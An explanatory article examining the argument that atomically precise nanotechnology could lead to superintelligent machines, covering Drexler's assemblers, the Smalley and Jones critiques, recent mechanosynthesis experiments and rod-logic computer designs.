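# Nanotechnology and machine intelligence beyond the human level

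## What is claimed about nanotechnology and machine intelligence

Nanotechnology is engineering with parts measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. A nanometre is about the width of a few atoms side by side. Since the 1980s, some engineers and forecasters have claimed that nanotechnology, carried far enough, would lead to superhuman machine intelligence, meaning a machine that outperforms the best humans in virtually all intellectual work. They argue that smaller parts would make computers faster, and that faster computers would make powerful machine minds possible. Some critics doubt that anyone can build the parts, some think that physics leaves less room for improvement than the enthusiasts suppose, and some deny that computing power is what machines lack.

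The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the cleverest people at almost everything, from social skills to wisdom and creative work in science. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else falls well short of this definition. Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious and whether it would consist of a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else.

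### Two meanings of one word

People use "nanotechnology" for two different things. The first, nanoscale engineering, means making devices with working parts of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, by any method. It is a large, established industry, and its most familiar product is the processor chip in a phone. Manufacturers use light and chemicals to print patterns on silicon, layer after layer, until the chip holds billions of transistors, the electrical switches that do the computing. The working parts of each transistor measure some tens of nanometres or less. Manufacturers deposit the material in bulk rather than placing atoms one at a time, and the chip still works if some atoms are out of place.

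Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) means using nanoscale machines to build products with nearly every atom in its designed place. It does not yet exist. Older texts call it molecular nanotechnology or molecular manufacturing. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler gave the example of an enzyme-like machine that adds carbon atoms to a small spot, layer on layer, to form a diamond fibre over fifty times as strong as the same weight of aluminium. He called a programmable machine of this kind an "assembler". It could bond atoms in almost any stable pattern, and so could build many things, including more assemblers. Chemists have disputed whether any such device could work.

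The difference between the two meanings of nanotechnology matters because evidence for one is poor evidence for the other. Forty years of success in chip-making do not show that an assembler is possible, and whether chips keep improving does not depend on whether assemblers are possible.

### Where the claim began

Most accounts start with a talk the physicist Richard Feynman gave to the American Physical Society at the California Institute of Technology on 29 December 1959, which he published as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960). Computers then filled whole rooms. Feynman asked why they had to, and imagined wires 10 or 100 atoms thick and circuits a few hundred nanometres across.

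Feynman argued for smaller computer parts partly by comparing computers with the brain. He could recognise a face at once, even at a different distance or in a different light, while no machine of the day could tell that quickly even that a picture showed a man. He attributed this to the brain having enormously more elements than a computer. The brain has room for them because they are microscopic. A computer with comparable abilities, built from the parts of 1959, might have to be the size of the Pentagon, and the world might not hold enough germanium for its transistors. It would need the output of a regional power system, and it would be slow, because signals crossing the building could not travel faster than light. Smaller parts ease all of these difficulties. With millions of times as many elements, he said, computers "could make judgments", and could choose a better method of calculation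 than the one their programmers had given them.

Feynman gave little support for that last step. He offered the brain as an example and appealed to the agreement of people who had studied the logical theory of computers, but he did not explain how a larger number of elements would produce judgment. Late in the talk he asked whether people might one day arrange atoms one by one, within the limits of chemical stability, and he saw nothing in physics against it. But his first suggestion for building the computer was to evaporate layers of metal and insulator, which is much closer to chip-making than to APM, and phones now recognise their owners' faces using printed chips.

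The talk's influence on later work is uncertain. Toumey (2008), in *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology*, observes that knowledgeable people often call the talk the origin of nanotechnology, and treats whether they are right as a question for historians.

Drexler made the claim in its full form. He wrote that assemblers would build circuits in three dimensions and to atomic precision. A simple mechanical computer with components a few atoms wide would fit into a hundredth of a cubic micron (a micron is a thousand nanometres), and one with a billion bytes of storage would fit into a box about the size of a bacterium. He also estimated that a brainlike device built with assemblers would run about a million times faster than a brain.

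### Routes from small parts to a greater mind

Nanotechnology might lead to a mind beyond the human level in at least three ways, each requiring something different of the technology.

The most direct route from nanotechnology to machine intelligence is a faster and denser computer. More switches fit into a given volume if they are smaller, and signals between them have less far to travel. In Drexler's mechanical computer, the signals would be moving rods. They would travel about 100,000 times more slowly than electrical signals did in the machines of the 1980s, but only a millionth as far, so each would arrive in about a tenth of the time. On this route nanotechnology supplies only the hardware, and someone still has to write the software or find a way for the machine to learn it.

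A second possibility is to copy a mind that already works. Whole brain emulation means running a particular brain as software, from a scan detailed enough to reproduce how it works. Small machines would serve mainly as instruments. Drexler expected neurobiologists to send virus-sized devices through the brain to study it cell by cell, and molecule by molecule where necessary. Engineers would then build artificial neurons and join them in the same pattern. He compared the process to photocopying a page, which can be done without reading it. The appeal is that nobody would need a theory of intelligence, though they would need to know how neurons behave and to be sure that the scan had left out nothing that matters. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a technical report that sets out a roadmap for the idea. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil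 on a much looser version, his hope of recreating his dead father. An AI would combine the father's papers and DNA with memories that "nanobots", or microscopic robots, had gathered from inside Kurzweil's own head.

The remaining route joins a living brain to a machine. Very small electrodes or sensors among the neurons would carry signals to and from a computer, and the person and computer together would do what the person alone could not. Feynman gave an early hint of such devices in his talk. He passed on a friend's idea of a mechanical surgeon that the patient would swallow, and added that other small machines might stay in the body permanently to help an organ that was working badly. Here the organ is the brain, and the aim is to do more than repair it. Whether the result would count as *machine* intelligence depends on how much of the thinking the machine does, and it surely would not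 count if the machine only helped the person look things up faster.

Only some of these routes require APM. Computers and implanted electrodes can both improve through ordinary nanoscale engineering, but Drexler's virus-sized explorers would need engineering much closer to atomic precision. The routes also overlap, because an emulated brain needs a very capable computer to run on.

### Faster, more numerous or better

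A machine could exceed human thought in more than one respect. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, describes each of them.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example, which *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes at length, is an emulated brain that runs at ten thousand times the biological rate. It would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed are equivalent to about four and a half years at the biological rate, which is roughly how long a thesis takes. A falling teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet.

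A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. Drexler took an example from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, who pointed out that if engineers can put the equivalent of one human mind into a metal skull, they can put ten thousand cooperating minds into a building. Size alone is not enough. *Collective superintelligence*, an entry by Leo and Pablo in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, requires the group's overall performance to vastly exceed that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Today's companies and universities do not meet this definition. Bostrom had excluded them in his earlier paper for a different reason, because nobody can hold a conversation with "the scientific community".

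A quality superintelligence can think thoughts that humans in practice cannot. The usual illustration is the gap between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee given a thousand years would still not prove a theorem, because it lacks a capacity, such as language, that more time would not supply. Pablo and Leo's definition in *Quality superintelligence* requires only that such a system be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

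A machine could have any one of these without the others. An emulation of an ordinary adult running at ten thousand times normal speed would be much faster than the original but no wiser. Ten thousand emulations running at normal speed would have the advantage of numbers, but each would take as long as a person to finish a sentence. A single machine that worked at human pace but saw connections no human could see would have only the advantage of quality. In a passage on brain emulation, Bostrom raises the possibility that emulations would surpass humanity in speed and size but not in quality.

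The forms of superintelligence also suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who ran ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching together would find it only a little sooner than one, unless they found a clever way to divide the search. These differences may shrink over time because, according to Bostrom, each form could eventually build the others.

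The most direct effect of nanotechnology would be to make a given program run faster, because switches would be smaller and quicker, and to allow more copies of it, because they would be cheaper. Smaller switches do not in themselves make the program's thinking better, so an argument that they would lead to better thinking needs another source for the improvement.

### The argument in five premises

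Three measurements come up all through the argument. Computer engineers usually count speed in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where a floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. They count power in watts. One watt is one joule of energy each second, and nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat. Dividing the power by the speed gives the energy per operation:

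energy per operation (joules) = power (watts) ÷ speed (FLOP/s)

A machine that does 10^15 FLOP/s on 1,000 watts uses a trillionth of a joule per operation. If it becomes a thousand times faster and the energy per operation stays the same, it will need a million watts, and its cooling system will have to remove that much heat.

With these terms in hand, the main argument comes to five premises.

1. Engineers can build the parts: switches, wires and memory far smaller than today's, perhaps with every atom in place.
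2. Those parts make a far better computer, with many more operations per second in the same space.
3. Heat does not cancel the gain.
4. The resulting computer exceeds what a human brain computes.
5. Someone can turn that much computation into superior intelligence.

Each premise depends on the ones before it, so doubts about them compound. A reader who gives each premise a four in five chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a one in three chance. Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, warned of this problem in his foreword to Drexler's book, where he compared looking ahead to building "a very tall and slender tower of reasoning". He proposed supporting each important step in several different ways before starting on the next.

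On the other hand, the conclusion could be true even if the argument fails. Bostrom's 1998 paper makes a case for superintelligence arriving in the first third of this century, based on the steady improvement of ordinary chips. It mentions molecular nanotechnology only in a note, as something to consider in the longer term. If conventional hardware alone can satisfy the fourth premise, the first three matter much less. Bostrom put the brain's capacity between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, a thousandfold range that makes it hard to say when a machine has exceeded that capacity.

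Drexler was more confident in some of the five premises than in others. He had no doubts about the first, and wrote that assemblers "definitely are feasible". He was more careful about heat, and allowed that cooling might limit his machines to slower average speeds. To show that this limit was tolerable, he described a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, full of circuits and cooling channels, that works a million times faster than a brain and gives off a million times the heat, so it uses the same energy per operation. The block draws fifteen megawatts, and three tons of water a minute carry the heat away. The cooling figures are consistent, since fifty kilograms of water a second, warmed by about 70 degrees Celsius, remove fifteen megawatts. But the example assumes, without showing, that molecular switches could run on so little energy per operation.

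Drexler conceded most on the fifth premise. He wrote that programming genuine artificial intelligence "will require new science", so he placed it beyond firm projection. Bostrom likewise held that hardware would not be enough, and that a machine modelled on the brain would also need the right learning rules, a suitable initial structure and rich sensory input. Drexler proposed to avoid the difficulty by copying the brain, which he thought "seems guaranteed to work" because it requires no new insight into the nature of thought. But this replaces an unsolved problem in programming with an unsolved problem in scanning, and the first result, if it worked, would be a human mind that runs faster.

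## Whether machines can be built atom by atom

The argument from nanotechnology to machine intelligence starts with a claim about chemistry. To build computer parts by APM, engineers would need mechanosynthesis, in which a machine holds a molecule and moves it to a chosen spot so that it forms a bond there. Chemists ordinarily mix enormous numbers of molecules in a flask, let heat knock them together at every angle, and choose conditions that favor the product they want.

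### How a machine would place an atom

A cycle of mechanosynthesis begins when a tool picks up a reactive fragment, an atom or small group of atoms that can form another bond. A positioning device moves the tool until the fragment faces its target, and must hold it there even though heat keeps every part of the device moving. The device then pushes the fragment against the target until a bond forms, and pulls the tool away. The fragment stays on the target if its bond to the tool breaks first. The device then loads the tool with a new fragment, or replaces the tool with a fresh one, and starts again.

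Pushing molecules together can help them react, as heat does in a flask. Two molecules often fail to react even when the reaction would release energy, because they must first pass through a higher-energy arrangement. The extra energy this takes is called the activation barrier. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) calculates this barrier for a hydrogen atom moving from a silicon surface to a carbon-tipped molecule. The transfer releases about 2 electronvolts (a unit of energy suited to single bonds). If the two sides are too far apart, a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts blocks the transfer. As the gap narrows, the barrier shrinks and then disappears, so the hydrogen crosses even at a few degrees above absolute zero.

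### Why the arm has to be stiff

A positioning arm behaves like a spring. Its stiffness, k_s, is the force needed to push the tip aside, divided by the distance it moves, in newtons per metre. A spring displaced by a distance x stores an energy of ½k_s x². At temperature T, heat gives this motion an average energy of ½kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Setting the two equal gives the typical distance by which heat shakes the tip off its mark in any one direction:

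x = √(kT / k_s)

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, kT is 4.14 × 10^-21 joules. For a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the tip's typical displacement is 2 × 10^-11 metres, or 0.02 nanometres. This is about an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond, which is 0.154 nanometres.

The arm is accurate enough only if its tip rarely strays much further than usual. Thermal displacements follow a bell curve. If a placement fails whenever the tip is more than 0.1 nanometres off target along one axis, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would miss about once in a million tries. An arm a tenth as stiff would have a typical displacement of 0.064 nanometres and would miss about one time in eight.

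Small arms are harder to hold steady than large ones, because stiffness falls in proportion to size when every dimension of a part shrinks equally. Drexler therefore based the machines in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) on diamond and similar materials. Rintamaki (2024), a student who examined the book chapter by chapter in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, holds that nothing else is really stiff enough for molecular machines. Cooling also steadies the arm. At 4 kelvin the one in the example would wander by only about 0.002 nanometres, which is one reason experimenters work at such temperatures.

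### Smalley's fingers

The best-known critic of Drexler's assemblers was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering the football-shaped carbon molecule C60. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, Smalley pointed out that the atoms in a reaction all influence one another. He reasoned that an assembler would have to control every atom in the neighbourhood to control the result, and would need a manipulator for each. But manipulators are themselves made of atoms, so that many would not fit in a region a nanometre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom would often stick to the manipulator and not come off in the right place, and he considered both problems fundamental.

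Drexler, Robert Freitas, Ralph Merkle and others replied later that year. They answered the first objection by noting that many reactions involve only two partners. A surface can hold one still while a single tool carries the other, so many fingers aren't necessary. They granted that stickiness would rule out some reactions, but saw no reason to think it would rule out all. They also pointed to the ribosome, the structure in living cells that builds proteins by joining amino acids in a specified order. Ribosomes position molecules and bond them together, so neither problem can be fundamental.

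That is a good answer to the claim that no molecular assembler of any kind is possible, but it does much less to show that a dry, diamond-like one is possible. Smalley turned to this narrower question when the two men debated in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. He accepted that something like an enzyme, one of the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, could do precise chemistry, but he asked where the assembler would get its enzymes and how it would repair them. Enzymes work in water, and the chemistry of living things, though varied, produces no silicon crystals or steel. An assembler that relied on enzymes would be limited to much the same materials as biology.

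Drexler answered that his machines would not use enzymes or water. He said they would prevent most side reactions by keeping molecules apart until the right moment, and would perform about a million steps a second. Smalley still thought that pushing two molecules together along a few directions would usually give the wrong product, and that very few reactions would suit the method.

By this point the disagreement had improved because experimenters could test it by pushing two molecules together and seeing what forms. The two sides had also argued about speed. Smalley had supposed that an assembler might place a billion atoms a second, a thousand times faster than Drexler proposed. Even at Smalley's rate, one assembler would need about 19 million years to place the atoms in 12 grams of carbon. Making visible quantities of material therefore requires vast numbers of assemblers, and Drexler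 planned for them to build one another.

### Jones on warm, sticky, unstable parts

Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, raised a different objection. He doubted that engineers could make tiny machines modeled on large ones, with rigid gears and bearings. He accepted that nanomachines are possible, since cells are full of them, and his book *Soft Machines* is largely about how they work. In 2008 he gave three physical reasons for his doubt.

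One concern was Brownian motion, the random jostling that heat produces. It hardly affects a gear in a car, but it bends and shakes a gear a few nanometres wide, which is a problem for a design that depends on close fits. Biological machines are floppy and use the jostling to work. Rintamaki replies that *Nanosystems* had already dealt rigorously with the concerns *Soft Machines* raises about positional uncertainty, mechanosynthesis and error correction. The formula above is the core of that reply. It is sound physics, but it gives a small displacement only if the finished part is as stiff as its design assumes.

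Jones's next reason was surface forces. If a part becomes ten times smaller in every dimension, its volume falls a thousandfold but its surface only a hundredfold, so forces between surfaces dominate. Parts may stick together or rub badly. Advocates of APM reply that designers can choose surfaces that do not react with each other and whose atoms do not interlock as they slide. That may well work for a single bearing, but a machine with thousands of moving parts would need it to work at every contact for years.

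He also worried that small diamond-like parts would not keep their shape. Surface atoms have no neighbours on one side, which leaves them with unused bonds, and they tend to shift until they can bond with each other. This affects only a thin layer of a large crystal, but that layer makes up much of a part a few nanometres wide, and some of the diamond may turn into something more like graphite. The usual remedy is to cap each unused bond with a hydrogen atom. This works for finished surfaces, but the builder has to remove the hydrogen from a site before adding anything there.

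Other specialists fell between Drexler and his critics. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked into APM in about 2015 and interviewed five people who knew the subject, including Drexler and Jones. They generally found it plausible that some form of APM was feasible in principle. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, thought it would work only with a limited range of materials. Drexler might not disagree, since *Nanosystems* covers only a limited range.

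### What the National Academies concluded

At the request of the US Congress, the National Academies gave an official opinion in 2006, in four pages of a longer review of the government's nanotechnology programme. The committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, according to Open Philanthropy's account, but it declined to rely on them. It wrote that the error rates, speeds and efficiencies such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and it recommended funding experiments that would connect with the theoretical models.

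This verdict gives both sides some support, but not much. The committee remarked that Drexler's questions were outside the mainstream of both science, which looks for new knowledge, and engineering, which mostly designs things that can be built soon. Few people had a professional reason to check his work, so the absence of known errors is weak evidence that there are none. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, reporting that it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. But Open Philanthropy observes that the Society's few pages on the subject seem to be about the free-moving assemblers of *Engines of Creation*, not the factory-like systems Drexler described later.

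### What experimenters have built

Most of the experiments use a scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a sharp conducting tip less than a nanometre above a surface and measures the tiny current that leaks across the gap. This current changes steeply with distance, so a map of it shows individual atoms. The tip can also push atoms around. In 1990, Don Eigler of IBM and a colleague reported spelling the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms on nickel at 4 kelvin. They positioned the atoms without making chemical bonds, as xenon hardly reacts with anything and the atoms merely rested on the metal.

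Experiments that broke and formed chemical bonds came later. Rintamaki gives special weight to a 2003 Japanese experiment in which researchers used a related instrument, the atomic force microscope, to remove single silicon atoms from a silicon surface and put others back, at 78 kelvin. A 2008 theoretical study proposed a full set of tools for building diamond, but Rintamaki, writing in 2024, knew of no published experiment that had directly followed it up.

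Other groups used electric current to help make bonds. As Barrera and colleagues describe, electrons from a tip can knock hydrogen atoms off a coated silicon surface, and gas molecules then attach at the bare spots. Physicists have made single-atom transistors this way. But the gas molecules arrive at random angles, and precise placement has worked for only a few elements, such as phosphorus and arsenic. Reactions driven by current are also hard to control. Kristina Rusimova, who led the research described in the University of Bath's *Controlling matter at the atomic level*, compared the competing outcomes of a single-molecule reaction to the roll of a die, and her team has been working on ways to make a chosen outcome more likely.

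CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has come closest so far to what Drexler had in mind. Its researchers reversed the microscope's usual arrangement. Their probe ends in a flat terrace of silicon tens of nanometres across, and the sharp points are molecules standing on the sample below. Each molecule has a rigid cage, three legs that grip the surface, and a head made of two carbon atoms capped with an iodine atom. Passing the probe over a molecule maps the atoms on the end of the probe, and the same molecule can then react with them. The product grows on the probe, and the operator gets a fresh tool by moving to the next molecule.

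Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used this arrangement to add carbon to silicon in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026). They used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms from a hydrogen-coated surface, which left two spare bonds at the chosen site. Some distance away, they raised the voltage on a tool molecule until its iodine cap came off, exposing a pair of carbon atoms. They aligned the pair with the site, set the voltage to zero so that no current flowed, and brought the two sides together. Each approach went 0.05 nanometres deeper than the last, and after each one they took a new image to check for changes. In their simulations, one carbon atom bonds to the silicon on the way in, and on the way out the pair breaks off from the tool, tips over and bonds to the silicon through the second carbon atom as well.

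Researchers repeated the cycle with nine tools to arrange 18 carbon atoms in an X. They also added a second pair of carbon atoms to a pair already in place, making a chain of four that nobody had reported before.

In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same tool on bare silicon, then redesigned it to remove silicon atoms.

| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Largest structure |
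|---|---|---|---|
| Removing hydrogen (Barrera and colleagues) | 4 K | 27 of 28 | single atoms |
| Adding a carbon pair to bare silicon (Blue and colleagues) | 4 K | 107 of 197 | about 5 operations in a row |
| Removing silicon with the redesigned tool (Blue and colleagues) | 4 K and 77 K | 63 of 63 and 100 of 100 | about 10 atoms removed |
| Adding a carbon pair to a prepared site (Cowie and colleagues) | 4 K | 184 of 197 | 18 atoms |
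| Adding a carbon pair to an existing pair (Cowie and colleagues) | 4 K | 45 of 49, then 27 of 32 | 8 atoms |

These figures partly settle the argument of 2003. Smalley was right that stickiness matters. In Blue and colleagues' calculations, the carbon pair's bond to the tool and its new bond to the silicon are almost equally strong, at 5.21 and 5.18 electronvolts. On bare silicon, the tool left its carbon behind only about half the time, and quite often it pulled away a silicon atom instead. But Smalley was wrong to think nothing could be done about it. On the hydrogen-coated, prepared surface, the same tool succeeded 93 per cent of the time. When the chemists swapped the germanium atom holding the carbon pair for a carbon atom and shortened the legs, the tool stopped depositing carbon and removed a silicon atom every time. All of these cases needed only a straight push, with no voltage.

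His broader prediction, that few reactions would suit the method, has not yet been confirmed or refuted. The company has demonstrated reactions with hydrogen, carbon pairs and silicon, and each needed its own combination of tool and surface.

Jones also gets some support. After Blue and colleagues removed neighbouring silicon atoms from the bare surface, the remaining atoms sometimes spontaneously moved and paired up in a new pattern, even at 4 kelvin. On the hydrogen-coated surface, Cowie and colleagues saw no change in their carbon pairs over days to weeks. Capping spare bonds therefore seems to keep a structure in place, at least in the cold, though neither experiment tested diamond.

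There are reasons to be cautious about these results. A tool that works 100 times out of 100 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. The researchers identify their products by comparing images with simulations, which is reasonable but indirect. Blue and colleagues also disclose that all the authors work or have worked for the company, that it has filed patents, and that it keeps the underlying data proprietary. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* notes that Freitas and Merkle, who had joined Drexler in answering Smalley earlier in the dispute, helped conceive the work and coauthored all three papers. None of this makes the results wrong, and the papers' detail should allow a well-equipped rival to try to repeat the work.

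### From eighteen atoms to a processor

A processor with a billion of the logic gates Drexler proposed in *Nanosystems* would need about a hundred billion times as many atoms as the carbon X. Logic gates are the basic switching units of a computer, and each of Drexler's would take up about 10^-26 cubic metres, or ten cubic nanometres. Diamond has about 176 atoms per cubic nanometre, so a solid diamond gate of that size would contain roughly 1,800 atoms. A billion of them would contain about 1.8 trillion, before counting any wiring or memory.

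Cowie and colleagues give no speed for their method, but it cannot be fast, because the operator takes an image after every small approach. Even if it placed one carbon pair a second, a single probe would need about 28,000 years to build the processor. A device working at the rate Drexler proposed, a million atoms a second, would take about twenty days, and a thousand such devices could do the job in half an hour. The plan thus depends on a thousand or more tiny arms, each working hundreds of thousands of times faster than the single probe. The arm in *Nanosystems* has about four million atoms, so building the first one would be a far larger job than anyone has attempted.

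Errors are just as serious. With a 93 per cent success rate, a pattern of nine placements comes out perfect a little over half the time, and a pattern of a hundred about once in a thousand tries. For an even chance of a flawless 1,800-atom gate built from carbon pairs, the failure rate would have to fall from about one in 15 to about one in 1,300. Repairs would relax this requirement. Blue and colleagues made a simple repair by using another tool to remove a stray silicon atom from the surface. A processor can also tolerate some dead gates if its designers include spares. But somebody or something has to find each mistake, which at present means taking another image.

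### Two ways forward

Researchers who want to build working machines have two main options. One is to keep improving the scanning probe, which already handles stiff materials and makes strong bonds. Besides the problems just described, it needs extreme cold and a very high vacuum. Automation could reduce the operator's work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. Such software does not make the scanner move faster, though. Rintamaki suspected that a molecular arm would be no faster than today's probes. A reader, Mark Friedenbach, objected in a note on the review that probes are slow because large crystals drive them, and that a nanoscale arm would not have this limitation. His objection seems right, but it applies only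 once such an arm has been built.

The other option is to start with biological molecules, which assemble themselves. In DNA origami, researchers choose the sequences of DNA strands so that a long strand folds into a planned shape. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) reports that researchers have made boxes, gears and rotors this way, and that one small batch yields about 10^12 copies. Each copy comes from a strand of about 7,000 DNA units and contains hundreds of thousands of atoms. The method therefore places far more atoms than a scanning probe does.

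DNA origami is much coarser than Drexler's designs, though. A typical flat piece has about 200 points where a chemist can attach a chosen molecule, spread over 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres. Neighbouring points are therefore about 7 nanometres apart, and one of Drexler's gates would fit easily between them. DNA and proteins are also soft. Diamond is a few hundred times stiffer than a typical protein, so by the formula for thermal displacement, a protein arm would move some fifteen to twenty times as far as a diamond arm of the same shape. Enzymes are proteins that nevertheless do exact chemistry, by wrapping around a molecule and holding it in place. Designing new proteins has become much easier, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for doing it by computer. But a protein that holds one molecule well is still far from being an arm that can reach any chosen spot.

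Drexler prefers the biological route, as do Jones and Adam Marblestone, a scientist who advised Open Philanthropy, while Moriarty was more enthusiastic about probes. Drexler wants to use soft machines to build somewhat harder ones, and those to build harder ones still, until he reaches diamond, but Jones doubts that anyone can get from soft machines to hard ones at all. His doubt is reasonable, because every intermediate machine would have to work well enough to make a better successor, and nobody has yet demonstrated such a series.

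Drexler and Jones also disagree about why progress has been slow. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that a lack of consensus about feasibility and how to proceed was stalling the field. Jones mainly blamed the difficulty of the science. The work in Ottawa offers some support for both views. A company with a clear goal and government money obtained the kind of result that Drexler's side had been predicting since the 1990s, but it took a team of 47 authors to report a pattern of eighteen atoms.

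## How a computer made of molecular parts would work

Even if engineers could put atoms wherever they wanted, they would still need a design for the computer. Drexler's best-known design, which he called rod logic, computes with sliding rods about a nanometre wide instead of electrical circuits. Marvin Minsky supervised Drexler's 1991 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, which became *Nanosystems* the following year.

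### One operation in rod logic

Each rod has two positions, which represent a bit. The rods lie in layers and cross at right angles, and each slides in its own channel inside a solid housing. Where two rods cross, each has a knob. In one position, the input rod's knob blocks the output rod's knob, so the output rod can slide only when the input rod is in its other position. Similarly, the voltage on one wire of a transistor controls whether current flows between two others.

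Any proposed computer part has to be able to form a NAND gate or something equally versatile. A NAND gate gives a 0 only when both its inputs are 1, and designers can build every other logic function out of NAND gates. To make one from rods, a designer runs an output rod across two input rods, A and B. An input rod that has slid forward counts as a 1. The knobs are in such places that each input rod blocks the output rod at 0 and frees it at 1. A clock, which is itself a mechanism of oscillating rods, then drives the parts in order:

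1. The clock pulls on the input rods. Those that are free to move slide to 1, and the others stay at 0.
2. While the input rods hold still, the clock pulls on the output rod through a spring. The rod slides if nothing blocks it. Otherwise the spring stretches and the rod stays where it is.
3. The output rod holds its position and acts as an input to the next rods it crosses.
4. The clock relaxes the rods in reverse order, and the springs give back most of their energy.

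| Input A | Input B | What the output rod does | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | stays, because A and B both block it | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | stays, because A blocks it | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | stays, because B blocks it | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | slides | 0 |

Here an output rod that doesn't move counts as a 1, the opposite of the rule for the inputs. This reversal causes no problem, because a designer can place the next knob to block in either position.

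The rods return to rest after every cycle, so the computer also needs registers to hold bits for later. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, explains a simplified version of Drexler's register. A ball sits in a short channel with a movable barrier across the middle. The register holds a 0 when the barrier traps the ball on one side and a 1 when it traps the ball on the other. To clear the register, the machine lowers the barrier, and heat makes the ball wander along the whole channel. A spring-loaded rod then pushes the ball to the 0 side. To store a 0, the machine raises the barrier again. To store a 1, it first uses an input rod to push the ball back across the middle, against the spring, and then raises the barrier.

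The machine can recover the energy used to compress the spring, but not the energy used to push the freely moving ball to one side. At room temperature, this lost energy is at least 2.87 × 10^-21 joules, the Landauer limit for erasing a bit.

### Why Drexler chose rods

Mechanical parts seem a strange choice for a fast computer because moving a rod means moving whole atoms, which are thousands of times heavier than electrons. Freitas puts the limit for mechanical switching at about 50 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and estimates that electronic devices might be 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. Drexler's gates would take about 100 picoseconds. Rintamaki points out that the gates in ordinary chips already switch in picoseconds.

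Engineers can calculate the behavior of rods more easily than that of electrons. A rod is either blocked or free, and the formula for how far heat shakes a positioning arm works for rods too. In parts a few atoms wide, electrons leak through barriers that would stop them in a larger device, and moving a single atom can change the current a good deal. Drexler therefore left electronic devices out of *Nanosystems*. Rintamaki dislikes this decision because he expects very small electronics to do well.

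Drexler meant the rods as a lower bound on what molecular computers could do, a point discussed in an appendix to *Nanosystems*. If a computer made of rods could reach a certain speed and size, the best molecular computer must do at least as well, whatever parts it uses.

Drexler's reasoning is valid, but his lower bound depends on the rods being possible to make and working as he calculated. Rintamaki reports that researchers studying mechanical computing at this scale found more kinds of friction than Drexler had allowed for, which made it less efficient. Drexler's energy figures are therefore less secure as a lower bound than his size figures, which depend mainly on how many atoms a knob and a channel need.

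### A processor 400 nanometres wide

Drexler combined these parts into a benchmark processor. Freitas lists its main figures:

| Feature | Design figure |
|---|---|
| Logic gates | about 1,000,000 |
| Registers | about 10,000 |
| Size | a cube about 400 nanometres wide |
| Mass | about 10^-16 kilograms |
| Speed | about 10^9 operations per second |
| Power | about 60 nanowatts (billionths of a watt) |

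The size is plausible given the parts. Freitas allows about 16 cubic nanometres for a gate, compared with Drexler's round figure of ten, and about 40 for a register. A million gates and 10,000 registers would take up about a quarter of the cube, leaving room for the drive rods, a flywheel that stores energy, and coolant pipes.

Dividing the speed by the power gives the efficiency:

10^9 operations per second ÷ (6 × 10^-8 watts) ≈ 1.7 × 10^16 operations per second per watt

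Rintamaki could not find an explicit calculation behind Drexler's claim of 10^16 instructions per second per watt, but this division produces it. The registers could generate more heat than the logic gates. Freitas gives a loss of 1.3 × 10^-23 joules per gate in each cycle, so a million gates running at a billion cycles a second would dissipate only 13 nanowatts. If all the registers erased a bit in every cycle, they would add at least 29 nanowatts.

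The cube has a volume of 6.4 × 10^-20 cubic metres, so about 16 trillion would fit into a cubic centimetre. Together they would carry out about 1.6 × 10^22 operations a second and give off nearly a million watts, roughly ten times what Drexler's cooling system could remove from that volume.

At a billion operations a second, a single processor of this kind would be ten times as fast as the typical desktop computer of 1998, by Freitas's figures, but slower than one core of a modern phone. The gain comes from fitting so many processors into so little space, and it helps only with work that programmers can divide among them. Freitas also equates the speed with a gigaflop, or 10^9 FLOP/s, which overstates the processor's performance because an instruction may only copy a number from one register to another, while multiplying two decimal numbers takes a lot of circuitry.

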